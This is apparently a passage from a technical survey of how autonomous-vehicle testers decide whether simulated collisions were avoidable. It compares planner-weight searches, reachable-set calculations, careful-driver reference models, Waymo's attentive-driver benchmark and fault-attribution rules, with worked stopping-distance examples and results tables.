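Suppose a path with gentle braking has a cost of 6 because it passes close to a parked lorry, while the cost of a path with hard braking is just the braking penalty, w₅. If w₅ is 10, the planner chooses gentle braking. If w₅ is 5, it chooses hard braking. New weights can therefore change which path the planner chooses, but they cannot add a path to the list, so they cannot prevent a collision if every listed path leads to one.

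Some weights have little effect on safety. Laurent and colleagues changed each of the planner's six weights separately, multiplying it by one of seven factors between 0 and 10, and ran the 42 altered planners in ten scenarios. Changing the speed-limit or curvature penalty never affected how close the car came to another object. Each of the other four weights affected this distance in three to six scenarios. In a scenario where two objects cross just ahead of the car, only the penalty for high lateral acceleration affected it. The experiment did not change several weights at once, which could have a larger effect.

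### Searching for the collision and the remedy

Calò and colleagues compared two searches. The sequential search, which follows industrial practice, first looks for a collision and then for weights that avoid it. The combined search looks for both at once. It uses a genetic algorithm in which each candidate consists of a scenario and a set of alternative weights (Calò, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*). The algorithm runs the scenario with the original weights and the alternative ones. It maximises the difference in danger between the two runs while minimising the difference between the two sets of weights.

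The combined search found more avoidable collisions, including in cases where the sequential search found none. Calò and colleagues explain that the sequential search may settle on collisions too severe for any configuration to avoid. Their abstract gives no counts, so the size of the advantage is unclear, but a simple calculation shows how it can arise.

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s, reacts after 0.5 seconds and has no free lane beside it. It brakes at 4 m/s² with its original weights and at 6 m/s² with the alternative weights. In the table, the measure of danger is the speed at which the car hits a stationary obstacle.

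| Obstacle appears at | Impact speed, original weights | Impact speed, alternative weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 15 m/s | 15 m/s | 0 |
| 20 m | 11.2 m/s | 8.7 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| 27 m | 8.3 m/s | Stops in time | 8.3 m/s |
| 33 m | 4.6 m/s | Stops in time | 4.6 m/s |
| 36 m | Stops in time | Stops in time | 0 |

A search for the most severe collision ends up at distances such as 5 metres, where the car hits the obstacle before it starts to brake. The second stage then tries one set of weights after another on a collision that none of them can prevent. The combined search instead maximises the last column, which is zero at such short distances and highest at about 26.25 metres, where the alternative weights begin to prevent the collision.

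The sequential search might do better with a different score in its first stage. *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses a score that favours collisions at low relative speed and with a small contact area, because a smaller change in speed or steering would avoid them. In the table, such a score would lead the first stage towards 33 metres rather than 5.

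The second objective keeps the remedy close to the planner that engineers use. Without it, the search could choose weights that make the car so cautious that it hardly moves. That would prevent most collisions, but engineers would learn little about the original planner. Calò and colleagues point out that even a small change may fix one collision and leave others unsolved, so in later work they searched for weights that solve several collisions together. They also consider that no single configuration is best, and some of them built a planner that adjusts its weights while driving. If every fixed configuration has some collisions that another would avoid, an avoidable collision may reflect a compromise between situations rather than a mistake in choosing the weights.

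### When a search finds no remedy

If a search finds another configuration or path that avoids the collision, the car could have avoided it. An alternative may still exist when the search finds none, and an experiment with two successive searches gives an idea of how often it is wrong to conclude that the collision was unavoidable.

In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020), Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues tested a simple planner at a junction where the other cars followed driving policies trained by trial and error. After each collision, they rewound the simulation by two seconds, a figure based on human reaction times, and tried up to 100 combinations of three planner parameters. If none avoided the collision, they replaced the planner with a different policy trained to avoid crashes. Each row below covers 15,000 tests.

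| Scene | Behaviour of other cars | Collisions | Avoided with new parameters | Avoided only by the other policy | Avoided by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns across | Diverse | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses from the side | Diverse | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

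The parameter search failed to avoid 270 of the 511 collisions, but the other policy avoided 136 of those. A tester who relied on the parameter search alone would have wrongly dismissed at least those 136.

Some of the remaining 134 collisions may also have been avoidable. At each step, the replacement policy considered 30 random actions and chose the one that a neural network rated least dangerous, so it could easily miss a narrow escape. Others look unavoidable, such as a group in which the other car left its course and drove at the ego vehicle.

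The successes also need checking, because the other cars in this experiment react to the ego vehicle. When the replacement policy brakes earlier, another driver may also behave differently and prevent the collision. Replaying the other cars' recorded movements rules this out.

A configuration that drives the whole scenario from the start may avoid hitting a red-light runner through timing alone, as in the earlier example. Rewinding by two seconds makes such luck less likely, but it also rules out remedies that require earlier action, such as keeping a longer following distance.

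Because nondeterminism alone can make a collision disappear, the tester should also rerun both configurations several times before crediting the new weights.

### Planning a way out before searching for a crash

*A2CoST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reverses the order of the sequential search. It first generates traffic in which a collision-free course exists, then searches for a version in which the tested system crashes. It uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which the user writes rules and constraints and a solver finds combinations of facts that satisfy them all.

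The scene is a straight, one-way motorway. Each vehicle has a position, a speed and a lane, and it can accelerate, brake, or merge left or right. The motion model moves a vehicle forward by its previous speed multiplied by the time step:

p(t + 1) = p(t) + v(t) · Δt.

The constraints forbid collisions between any of the vehicles. The solver's goal is for the vehicle that the tested system will later replace to end up ahead of all the others in a given lane. A scenario in which other cars box this vehicle in cannot meet that goal, so the solver never produces it.

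The model is coarse at Δt = 1 second. A car that accelerates steadily from 20 to 22 m/s covers 21 metres in one second, but the model moves it only 20. The solver's plan therefore suggests that a safe course exists, but doesn't prove that one exists in a detailed simulation. A second stage proves this in two steps.

1. The tested system takes over its vehicle. A search varies when the other cars start each manoeuvre, how long they take and how hard they accelerate or brake, until the tested system collides.
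2. The planned vehicle returns, and the other cars repeat exactly the movements that led to the collision. The program draws random values for the planned vehicle's manoeuvres until a run ends without a collision.

The published algorithm has no stopping rule for its second step. If the first step changes the traffic so much that the planned manoeuvres no longer work, the program could run indefinitely. A practical version needs a time limit, and a scenario that reaches the limit would remain undecided.

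Wang and colleagues tested a standard combination of car-following and lane-changing rules against three other cars from three starting positions. They generated 1,000 plans for each position and ran every method with five random seeds. A2CoST performed better overall than random search and a reinforcement-learning method, whose times to the first collision varied widely. It also worked with five other cars. In CARLA, it found two avoidable collisions involving Learning by Cheating, a learned driving system.

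A2CoST's traffic was also more realistic. Wang and colleagues compared the traffic from each method with recordings from a US motorway using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution must shift to match another. For acceleration, the distance was 0.96 for A2CoST, 4.71 for reinforcement learning and 4.32 for random search. Part of this advantage comes from A2CoST's limits on acceleration and braking, which it keeps between 2 and 4 m/s². The timing results count all collisions, so they do not show how many of the other methods' collisions were avoidable.

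A2CoST's remedies benefit from knowing in advance what the other cars will do. The solver plans all the vehicles together, so the planned car may start to overtake before another car gives any sign of changing lanes. The remedy proves that a safe course existed, but a real driver might have had no reason to choose it. Wang and colleagues also note that their model does not cover every scenario or work for city streets.

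### Computing every path the car could take

A program can compute where the car could be at each moment instead of trying alternatives one at a time. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) defines a "forward reach-avoid set" as all states that a vehicle can reach at time t without entering a forbidden state on the way. For a collision, the forbidden states are those in which the car overlaps another object. If the set is empty at any time, no path avoids the collision.

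*Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) calculates a similar set, the drivable area, for a car choosing its route. At each step, the program finds the positions and speeds the car could reach with its available acceleration and braking. It keeps those that lie in free space and within the speed limit, and adds the lanes the car could move into. A tester can apply the same calculation to a recorded collision, using the simulator's exact record of where every other vehicle was.

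In Case A, an obstacle appears 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. If the car brakes immediately at 6 m/s², it covers 15t − 3t² metres in t seconds, which is the shortest distance possible. After half a second that distance is 6.75 metres, so the car can still be anywhere between 6.75 and 12 metres along the road. After one second it is 12 metres, so the drivable area is empty and the collision was unavoidable. This calculation covers every possible response, while the follow-up runs cover only the responses the system produced.

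The result depends on what the calculation allows the driver to do. Case C, with the obstacle at 26 metres, counts as avoidable because a car that brakes instantly needs only 18.75 metres. If the tester requires the car to continue unchanged for its 0.5-second reaction time, the car needs 26.25 metres and the collision becomes unavoidable. If the calculation also enforces the speed limit, an empty set may mean only that no legal path was safe, even though the car could have cleared the junction by briefly speeding.

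Repeating the calculation from later points in the recording shows when the collision became unavoidable. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) describes earlier work that uses the first moment at which the set becomes empty to estimate the time left to react. In Case B, where the obstacle is 35 metres away, the set becomes empty after 1.08 seconds. The slow system reacts after 1.5 seconds, which is 0.42 seconds too late.

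Programs usually have to approximate the set. If the approximation is too large, an empty result still proves that the collision was unavoidable, but a non-empty one may contain only paths that no real car can follow, such as those that require full braking and full steering at the same time. If the approximation is too small, any path left in it proves that the collision was avoidable, but an empty result is inconclusive.

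*Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* generates possible paths from different starting times and identifies the safe ones. It reports up to 80 accidents per hour of testing, and an ideal system acting two seconds before impact could have avoided more than 90% of them. *Teach-to-Crash* uses a simpler stopping-distance rule, by which 39.8% of collisions were avoidable with CARLA's built-in autopilot and 84.1% with a learned controller in the same set-up. The share of avoidable collisions therefore depends on the driving controller as well as the scenario generator.

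### Defects that new weights cannot repair

Tran and colleagues object that Calò and colleagues' definition assumes an otherwise correct system with badly chosen weights. A collision may instead result from a defect in perception, control or the planner's logic, which changing the weights cannot repair. They add that the definition depends on one planner's design. It cannot apply directly to the end-to-end systems that Tang and colleagues describe, in which a single learned module converts sensor data into driving commands and has no separate cost function to adjust.

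The objection holds for dismissed collisions. In Case D, the perception module never detects an obstacle 40 metres ahead, so the planner scores its paths as if the road were empty, and no reasonable weights make it stop. A search would also find no way to avoid the slow system's collision at 35 metres if the car already brakes as hard as it can once it reacts. A tester who took these failed searches as proof of false alarms would dismiss two real failures, as happened with the similarity relation.

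This objection is weaker for confirmed collisions. If new weights prevent a collision, a safe course existed, whatever caused the original crash. For example, weights that favour a lower speed might compensate for an obstacle detector that responds late. The collision was avoidable, but an engineer who adopts those weights will leave the detector's defect in place.

Considering a wider range of alternatives addresses much of the rest. Nishiyama and colleagues' replacement policy does not depend on the tested planner's parameters, and the drivable area does not depend on any of the tested system's software. A drivable area computed from the simulator's record classifies both Case D and the slow system's collision as avoidable. If the planner has weights, changing them is still worth trying first, because a successful search also gives the engineer a possible repair. In one of Nishiyama and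 colleagues' collisions, the planner braked for a car that had stopped in a bend, then lost track of it and accelerated into it. A wider field of attention should have prevented the crash, though the engineers would still have to check how it affected driving elsewhere.

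## Would a careful driver have avoided the collision?

Changing a planner's weights shows what that one planner could have done. A tester can also replace the whole driving system with a reference driver, a simple model of a human driver, and calculate whether it would have collided in the same scenario. If the tested system collides and the reference driver doesn't, the collision counts as avoidable. This method applies the same standard to every driving system, including learned ones that have no planner weights to adjust. But the result depends on how good a driver the tester chooses as the reference.

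### How the careful driver brakes

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) describes a "competent and careful" driver who reacts to danger in fixed steps.

1. The driver notices the hazard. When a car cuts in from the next lane, this happens once it has strayed 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that the situation is dangerous.
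3. Another 0.75 seconds pass while the driver moves from the accelerator to the brake and the car begins to slow.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² and stays there.

For a stationary obstacle that the driver notices at once, the stopping distance from speed v is

d = 1.15v + (0.6v − 0.06a) + (v − 0.3a)² / (2a), with a = 7.6 m/s².

The terms are the distances the car covers before braking, while braking builds up, and at full braking. At 15 m/s they are 17.25, 8.54 and 10.64 metres, about 36.4 metres in total.

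The evidence behind these numbers is uneven. The 0.375 metres is half the median width over which cars weave within their lane. The 0.75 seconds is the delay that Japanese police and courts assume, but a World Health Organization manual uses one second. The braking rate comes from emergency stops by 183 drivers with safe-driving training, but 67 ordinary drivers in the same study managed only about 6.8 m/s².

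The 0.4-second judgement time has the weakest support. It comes from 20 ordinary drivers in a driving simulator, who took about 0.8 seconds to judge their first cut-in and about 0.4 seconds in the second trial, when they were expecting one. The association chose the shorter time to represent an attentive driver. Using 0.8 seconds would add six metres to the stopping distance at 15 m/s.

The careful driver in this model only brakes. The association acknowledges that steering can avoid some collisions that braking can't, but a swerve may endanger other road users. The model also applies only when someone else creates the danger. If the ego vehicle changes lanes in front of another car, the standard is whether it leaves enough room for that car to continue without sudden braking or steering.

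When the car ahead brakes suddenly, or leaves the lane to reveal a stopped vehicle, the careful driver starts with a two-second gap, which is 30 metres at 15 m/s. This helps decide when to start judging the system. A system that chose to follow at 10 metres can fail the test even if nobody could have stopped from there, because a careful driver would not have been so close.

### The model in regulations and standards

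UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which despite their name are automated driving systems rather than driver assistance. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), it was the first regulation to consider a system that takes over all the driving for part of a journey. The regulation divides critical scenarios into preventable and unpreventable ones according to what a competent and careful human driver could do. An annex provides two driver models as guidance. One has the same reaction times and braking rate as the Japanese model, and the other represents a driver who anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it.

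According to the annex, an automated system may prevent some of the collisions that count as unpreventable for a human driver.

Tran and colleagues report that both the UN regulation and the international standard ISO 34502 adopted the association's way of dividing traffic into scenario classes, such as cut-ins and sudden braking. This does not show that ISO 34502 requires the driver model's reaction times.

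Newer rules extend the human standard beyond lane keeping. On 24 June 2026, the UN adopted its first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which are due to take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). According to the law firm Bennett Jones in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, these vehicles must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A manufacturer therefore needs a way to determine what such a driver would have done.

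### Does the model drive like a careful person?

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models from Regulation No. 157 on 38 near-crashes from a study of everyday driving in the United States. In each one, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the driver behind had braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking and kept the car at constant speed until the model triggered braking and took over. The car that cut in followed its original path.

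The Japanese model braked in 34 of the 38 events. It braked later than the human in 27 of these, and the median difference across all 34 was half a second. It crashed in three events. Only 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash without braking, so the model failed in about one in eight of the cases that required a response.

All three crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly, and the fixed delays explain why. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide, so its side starts 0.85 metres from the lane marking. If it drifts across at 0.5 m/s, it has moved about 0.95 metres and barely crossed the marking when the careful driver starts to brake. At 1.8 m/s, the highest lateral speed the association assumes for cut-ins, it has moved about 2.4 metres by then and is 1.6 metres inside the ego vehicle's lane.

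The anticipating model had the opposite weakness. It never collided, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, and in five of those by more than two seconds. In one event it reacted to a car two lanes away.

The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to the models because it covers only events in which the human avoided a crash, so it could not show a model avoiding a crash that a person had not. However, only three of the 685 events from which the sample came were crashes. The drivers were not chosen for their skill, and two thirds were under 35. Olleja and colleagues consider them average or worse, so a careful driver should have reacted earlier than they did.

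A reference driver that brakes too late makes testers dismiss real failures as false alarms. One that brakes at the slightest movement makes them count false alarms as real failures, because it may already have slowed for a harmless wobble before the dangerous manoeuvre begins.

The result also depends on how the scenario is described. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* compares how driver models perform in recorded traffic and in simplified versions of the same events. Simplifying the events influenced the results to a degree that depended on the type of scenario, the driver model and the test criteria. A fuzzer's scenario is already an exact list of parameters, so this problem mainly affects testers who rebuild real events.

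Using a single fixed driver also makes the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions look sharper than it is. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) instead gives each scenario a probability that a skilled and attentive driver would collide. Suppose the delay before braking varies uniformly between 0.9 and 1.4 seconds, rather than always being 1.15. At 15 m/s, drivers then need between 32.7 and 40.2 metres to stop. With an obstacle at 35 metres, about 31% of them would stop in time, whereas the fixed model classifies the collision as unavoidable. The tester still has to decide how low the probability of colliding must be for a collision to count as avoidable.

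### U-turns and swerves in front of eight systems

Tran and colleagues use the Japanese model to judge two kinds of encounter with oncoming traffic. They compute the careful driver's path through each scenario and check whether it meets the other car's path. If the paths don't meet, the scenario is collision-avoidable, and any system that crashes in it violates the benchmark. A sentence after this definition reverses it, but the results follow the definition as given here.

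In the first kind, an oncoming car makes a U-turn at 10 or 15 km/h with its steering at full lock. Its turning radius is 2.5 / sin 30° = 5 metres for a wheelbase of 2.5 metres and a steering angle of 30 degrees. The careful driver notices the danger when a corner of the turning car enters any lane on the ego vehicle's side of the road, and starts to brake 1.15 seconds later.

Repeating the calculation for many speeds and distances gives the avoidability boundary. With the ego vehicle at 20 km/h, one lane away from the innermost lane, and the other car turning at 10 km/h, a U-turn that starts 15 metres ahead leads to a collision, but one that starts 16 metres ahead does not. The careful driver needs only about 10 metres to stop, but keeps driving until the turning car crosses into the driver's side of the road.

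In the second kind, an oncoming car swerves around an obstacle, enters the ego vehicle's lane and returns to its own. It moves sideways at 1.0 to 1.4 m/s.

The researchers selected scenarios just on the avoidable side of the boundary and ran each one three times per system. They tested Autoware, six learned driving agents, and a version of Autoware with a safety shield. The shield estimates the time to collision with every detected object and triggers emergency braking when any estimate falls below two seconds. Across all systems, 176 of 426 runs (41%) ended in a collision.

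| System | Collisions in U-turn runs | Collisions in swerve runs |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 9 of 72 | 44 of 72 |
| Autoware with shield | 0 of 30 | 3 of 72 |
| InterFuser | 6 of 12 | 17 of 18 |
| LAV | 6 of 12 | 0 of 18 |
| TransFuser | 1 of 12 | 18 of 18 |
| Latent TransFuser | 6 of 12 | 18 of 18 |
| Late Fusion | 6 of 12 | 18 of 18 |
| Geometric Fusion | 6 of 12 | 18 of 18 |

The scenarios are deliberately close to the limit, so the 41% is not an accident rate. The rows are also not directly comparable, because the learned agents drove at only 14 km/h, since several cannot go much faster, while Autoware also drove at up to 40 km/h and in a different simulator. At 14 km/h, Autoware collided in none of its 12 U-turn runs and in 5 of its 18 swerve runs.

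Every system avoided the turning car when the ego vehicle was in the innermost lane. All the U-turn collisions happened when the ego vehicle was one lane further from the oncoming traffic. Tran and colleagues suggest that the systems may give less attention to an oncoming car when it is further to the side. In one of Autoware's U-turn collisions, the predicted path of the turning car was still a diagonal line leading off the road 1.7 seconds before impact. The prediction did not become correct until a second later.

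Autoware collided in 53 of 102 runs without the shield and 3 of 102 with it, across the 34 scenarios in which both versions ran. These counts do not measure how often the shield would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

The clear runs also support the benchmark's verdicts. Every scenario had at least one, although Autoware's outcomes sometimes varied between identical runs. Because the other car follows a fixed path, a clear run shows that a safe response existed and that the boundary is not too strict. Clear runs don't test the other side of the boundary, where a system that steers or reacts faster might avoid collisions that the careful driver cannot.

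The benchmark catches failures that comparing similar scenarios would miss. Four of the agents collided in all 18 of their swerve runs, across six combinations of speed, sideways speed and distance. A tester who used some of these scenarios as follow-up runs for the others would find no run without a collision and dismiss all 72 collisions. The careful driver avoids the oncoming car in all six combinations, so the benchmark counts all 72 as real failures.

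### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, also compares its system with a model of a human driver. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes tests in which another road user creates a conflict and the ego vehicle has to take urgent evasive action. The model represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict.

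The team collects potentially dangerous situations from human driving data, from its own test drives and from experts who know where the vehicles will operate. It then simulates them with sensor data from a test track, public roads or a simulator. The team uses the reference driver's results to help set the acceptance criterion, which covers both collisions and serious injuries. It applied the method to the taxi services in San Francisco and Phoenix.

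Measuring injury risk accounts for braking that softens an impact without preventing it. In Waymo's simulations of 16 conflicts from Chandler, Arizona, the modeled attentive driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and Waymo's system reduced it by 93%. The system also did better than the model in each event.

The same idea can improve the careful-driver test. With an obstacle at 35 metres, the careful driver from the Japanese model hits it at 4.7 m/s. The slow system from the earlier examples, which reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², hits it at 8.7 m/s. A tester who checks only whether each driver collides would dismiss the system's collision. Comparing impact speeds shows that the system did worse than a careful human. This comparison fits the association's principle that a system should reduce the harm from a foreseeable collision that it cannot prevent.

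### A rule without a reaction time

*Teach-to-Crash*, from September 2026, replaces the driver model with a check of the available room. Under the rule described earlier, 5 metres of free space to the side is enough for a collision to count as avoidable. Otherwise, the clear road ahead must be longer than

d = v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5.

The paper calls these values heuristic choices, not figures from a validated standard. The formula has no separate term for reaction time. At 15 m/s it gives about 18.8 metres, and the car covers the 1.5-metre margin in only 0.1 seconds.

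The condition about space to the side is weaker still, because it does not depend on whether the car has time to use that space. If an obstacle appears 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, the car reaches it in a third of a second. Even with an instant reaction and a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s², the car would move only about 0.3 metres to the side. The rule would still classify the collision as avoidable if the car had an empty lane and a hard shoulder beside it.

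*Teach-to-Crash* uses the rule to compare three test generators in CARLA. Its own generator has one language model write scenarios and a stronger one redirect the search when it stalls. ChatScene also uses a language model, while PAFOT uses a genetic algorithm. The table shows the share of collisions that the rule classified as avoidable with CARLA's built-in autopilot at two target speeds.

| Generator | 60 mph (97 km/h) | 48 mph (77 km/h) |
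|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | 23.6% | 78.7% |
| PAFOT | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| *Teach-to-Crash* | 39.8% | 80.3% |

Part of the rise at the lower speed comes from the formula. A car needs 56.8 metres of clear road at 60 mph but only 36.9 metres at 48 mph, so more collisions pass the test. PAFOT's rate did not change, possibly because some of its searches end up placing another car right beside the ego vehicle, where a shorter stopping distance helps little.

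*Teach-to-Crash* has the highest rate at both speeds, but its language model was instructed to prefer avoidable collisions and was shown how the rule classified recent collisions. The tool was therefore partly optimizing for the measure the paper uses to compare it with the others. Its 39.8% rate also varied between runs by about 18 percentage points either way.

At the 60 mph setting, the learned controller TransFuser had more than twice the autopilot's rate. This could mean that TransFuser misses more chances to avoid a crash, or that it drives more slowly or gets into different kinds of collision. The rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

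### An obstacle at 30 metres

Whether a collision counts as avoidable can depend on the standard used. Suppose an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, with no room to either side, and the car hits it. Under *Teach-to-Crash*'s rule the collision was avoidable, because the car needed only 18.8 metres to stop. Under the careful-driver standard the collision was unavoidable, because the careful driver needs 36.4 metres to stop and would have hit the obstacle at 9.9 m/s.

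The careful driver brakes harder than the *Teach-to-Crash* formula assumes. Nearly all of the 17.6-metre difference comes from the 17.25 metres the car covers before the driver starts to brake. For the cases from earlier sections, the table shows results under both standards and for the sound driving system in those examples, which reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The clear road is measured from the moment the obstacle appears.

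| Obstacle appears at | *Teach-to-Crash* rule (18.8 m) | Sound system (26.25 m) | Careful driver (36.4 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m (Case A) | Unavoidable | Unavoidable | Unavoidable |
| 26 m (Case C) | Avoidable | Unavoidable | Unavoidable |
| 30 m | Avoidable | Avoidable | Unavoidable |
| 35 m (Case B) | Avoidable | Avoidable | Unavoidable |
| 40 m (Case D) | Avoidable | Avoidable | Avoidable |

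If a fuzzer placed obstacles evenly between 0 and 60 metres ahead, the two outer standards would disagree about 29% of the positions.

In Case D, the perception module never detects the obstacle. Comparing similar scenarios led to a false dismissal, but a careful driver would have stopped 3.6 metres short, so the careful-driver standard correctly identifies a real failure. The result is reversed in Case B, where the follow-up runs showed that the system can stop for an obstacle at 35 metres. The careful driver cannot, so a tester who relied on that standard would dismiss a defect that engineers could repair.

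### Which standard should a machine meet?

A human standard makes sense for deciding whether a vehicle may go on the road. It is easy to explain, the same for every manufacturer, and in line with the new UN rules. A system that crashes where a careful driver would not has failed by any reasonable measure. But the model of the careful driver has to be accurate. If it brakes half a second later than ordinary people do, a system can match it and still crash where they would not.

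For finding defects, the same standard is too lenient. A computer doesn't need time to move a foot between pedals, so the fact that a human would also have crashed at 30 metres doesn't show that the software worked properly. The slow system's real failures lie between 26.25 and 41.25 metres, and the careful-driver test confirms only those beyond 36.4 metres, or about 32%. That is far more than the 3.3% that the similarity relation confirms with a tolerance of half a metre, but it still misses about two thirds.

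A standard close to the physical limit produces false alarms instead. Sensors need time to register an object and software needs time to process the data, so a system that reacts in 0.5 seconds may meet its specification and still hit an obstacle at 20 metres. Reporting that collision as a real failure would send engineers looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

Combining the standards is therefore more useful than choosing one. When there is no room to steer, a tester can dismiss collisions with obstacles that appear closer than the physical limit, provided the car braked as it should. Collisions with obstacles that appear beyond the careful driver's stopping distance are failures that the manufacturer has to fix. Between those distances, the right standard is the reaction time and braking rate in the system's own specification. If that specification allows more than a second to react,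 the tester should question it too.

Demanding ever earlier reactions also has a drawback. A system that braked for every small sideways movement would avoid more cut-in collisions, but it would slow down needlessly and surprise the drivers behind it. Olleja and colleagues argue that an automated system should generally brake neither later nor earlier than a good model of a careful driver.

Careful driving also involves more than reaction time. The association leaves out situations in which danger is only possible, such as following a lorry whose load looks likely to fall, because it considers uniform tests inappropriate for them. A careful driver would drop back before the load fell. If the calculation starts when the load hits the road, a system that stayed close behind the lorry may appear to have had no way to avoid the collision.

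## Can a collision be judged by who was at fault or which module failed?

The careful-driver test requires calculating what another driver would have done. Other oracles use only the recording of the collision. Some determine which road user was at fault, and others try to identify which module of the driving system failed. Neither kind directly tests whether the collision could have been avoided.

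### Recording that something went wrong

*Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveFuzz, a fuzzer with three oracles. The first reports any collision. The second reports speeding, leaving the lane and running a red light. The third reports a car that stands still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason, such as a red light.

None of them takes into account who was to blame. DriveFuzz instead restricts the scenarios. A run starts only after every object is in place, other road users begin at least a few metres apart, and other vehicles drive no faster than about 32 km/h. The earlier counts of DriveFuzz accidents showed that these limits do not remove every false alarm.

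Kim and colleagues tested the oracles by provoking five kinds of misbehaviour 100 times each. The oracles missed only four lane departures. For collisions, the researchers had another vehicle drive into the ego vehicle from behind and counted each alarm as correct. The alarms did correctly detect contact, but they were not evidence of a defect in the driving system.

### Deciding who was at fault

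ASF, the 2021 fuzzer by Hu and colleagues, adds a liability judgement in four steps.

1. The simulator reports the two parties and the point of contact.
2. ASF retrieves the navigation history from before the collision.
3. It uses both sources to work out which party was at fault.
4. If the ego vehicle was at fault, ASF stores the scenario for an engineer to investigate.

One sentence in the paper describes the last step in reverse, but the published algorithm stores the at-fault cases, which fits the tool's purpose. The paper omits the rules used in the third step, so readers cannot predict how ASF would classify a particular collision.

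In one collision that ASF found, Apollo was at fault and its software was also defective. It hit a traffic cone on a solid double yellow line after deciding to borrow the lane to its left because of stopped vehicles nearby, without checking whether it was allowed to cross the line.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) provides a complete set of fault rules, based on the driving benchmark nuPlan.

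| Type of contact | Is the ego vehicle at fault? |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle is stationary | No |
| The other vehicle is stationary | Yes |
| The ego vehicle drives into a vehicle ahead | Yes |
| Another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind | Only if the ego vehicle is changing lanes |
| The vehicles touch side to side | Only if the ego vehicle is changing lanes |
| The contact involves a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian | Always |

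These rules are easy to automate, but they ignore how much time the ego vehicle had to react. Suppose it approaches a green light at 15 m/s, and another car runs the red light in full view when the ego vehicle is 45 metres from the point where their paths cross. The sound driving system from the earlier examples would stop 18.75 metres short. A system that ignores the other car collides with it three seconds later. The other driver is to blame, but the ego vehicle had time to brake.

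Under the nuPlan rules, the same mistake by the driving system can get a different verdict depending on which car strikes the other. The ego vehicle is at fault if its front hits the crossing car, but not if the crossing car arrives a moment later and hits the ego vehicle's door.

The rules can also produce false alarms. In Case A, a stationary obstacle appears 12 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. Under the rules, the vehicle is at fault for hitting the obstacle, even though it could not have stopped in time.

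Kim and colleagues count some collisions as defects even though the automated car was not at fault. Autoware and CARLA's Behavior Agent both detected vehicles approaching from the side or from behind, but their planners accounted only for objects in front and took no evasive action. A rule based on fault would discard most of these collisions, but whether the car could have avoided them depends on the space around it.

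"Responsibility" for a collision can mean avoidability rather than fault. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) attribute a collision to the driving system if a reference driver would have avoided it. They compared three reference models on the collisions from their generator. All three would have avoided 73.8% of the collisions, and none would have avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, the attribution depends on which model is used.

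### Judging the other car's manoeuvre

Dynasto, the tool by Humeniuk and colleagues, trains another car to cause collisions on a two-lane motorway. Its validity rules assess whether that car gave the ego vehicle a fair chance to react. A collision is invalid if, at any time before the impact, the other car did one of the following:

- cut in ahead of the ego vehicle at less than the safe distance
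- braked ahead of it in the same lane at less than the safe distance
- accelerated behind it in the same lane.

All other collisions count as valid failures. The rules are written in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that change over time. The cut-in rule is

φ = ◇[0, T] (CutIn ∧ Unsafe),

where T is the time of the collision, ◇[0, T] means "at some moment between 0 and T", and ∧ means "and". CutIn is true when the other car has just changed lanes and is now ahead of the ego vehicle in the same lane. Unsafe is true when the gap at the start of the manoeuvre is shorter than the safe distance, which comes from the formula given earlier for Dynasto.

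Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s and the other car cuts in at 20 m/s. The safe distance is 5 + 62.5 − 40 + 5 = 32.5 metres. If the other car cuts in 30 metres ahead and the ego vehicle hits it, the cut-in rule excludes the collision as invalid. The rule would not exclude the collision if the other car had cut in 35 metres ahead.

The formula allows for the other car braking to a standstill. If that car continues at 20 m/s, the ego vehicle only has to slow by 5 m/s, which uses 0.2 × 5 + 5² / (2 × 5) = 3.5 metres of the gap. A system that hits the car after a cut-in at 30 metres has a serious defect, but the rule discards the collision.

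Under the braking rule, a collision can be invalid even when the ego vehicle was tailgating. When both cars travel at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 10 metres. If the ego vehicle closes the gap to 8 metres and the other car then brakes, the resulting collision is invalid.

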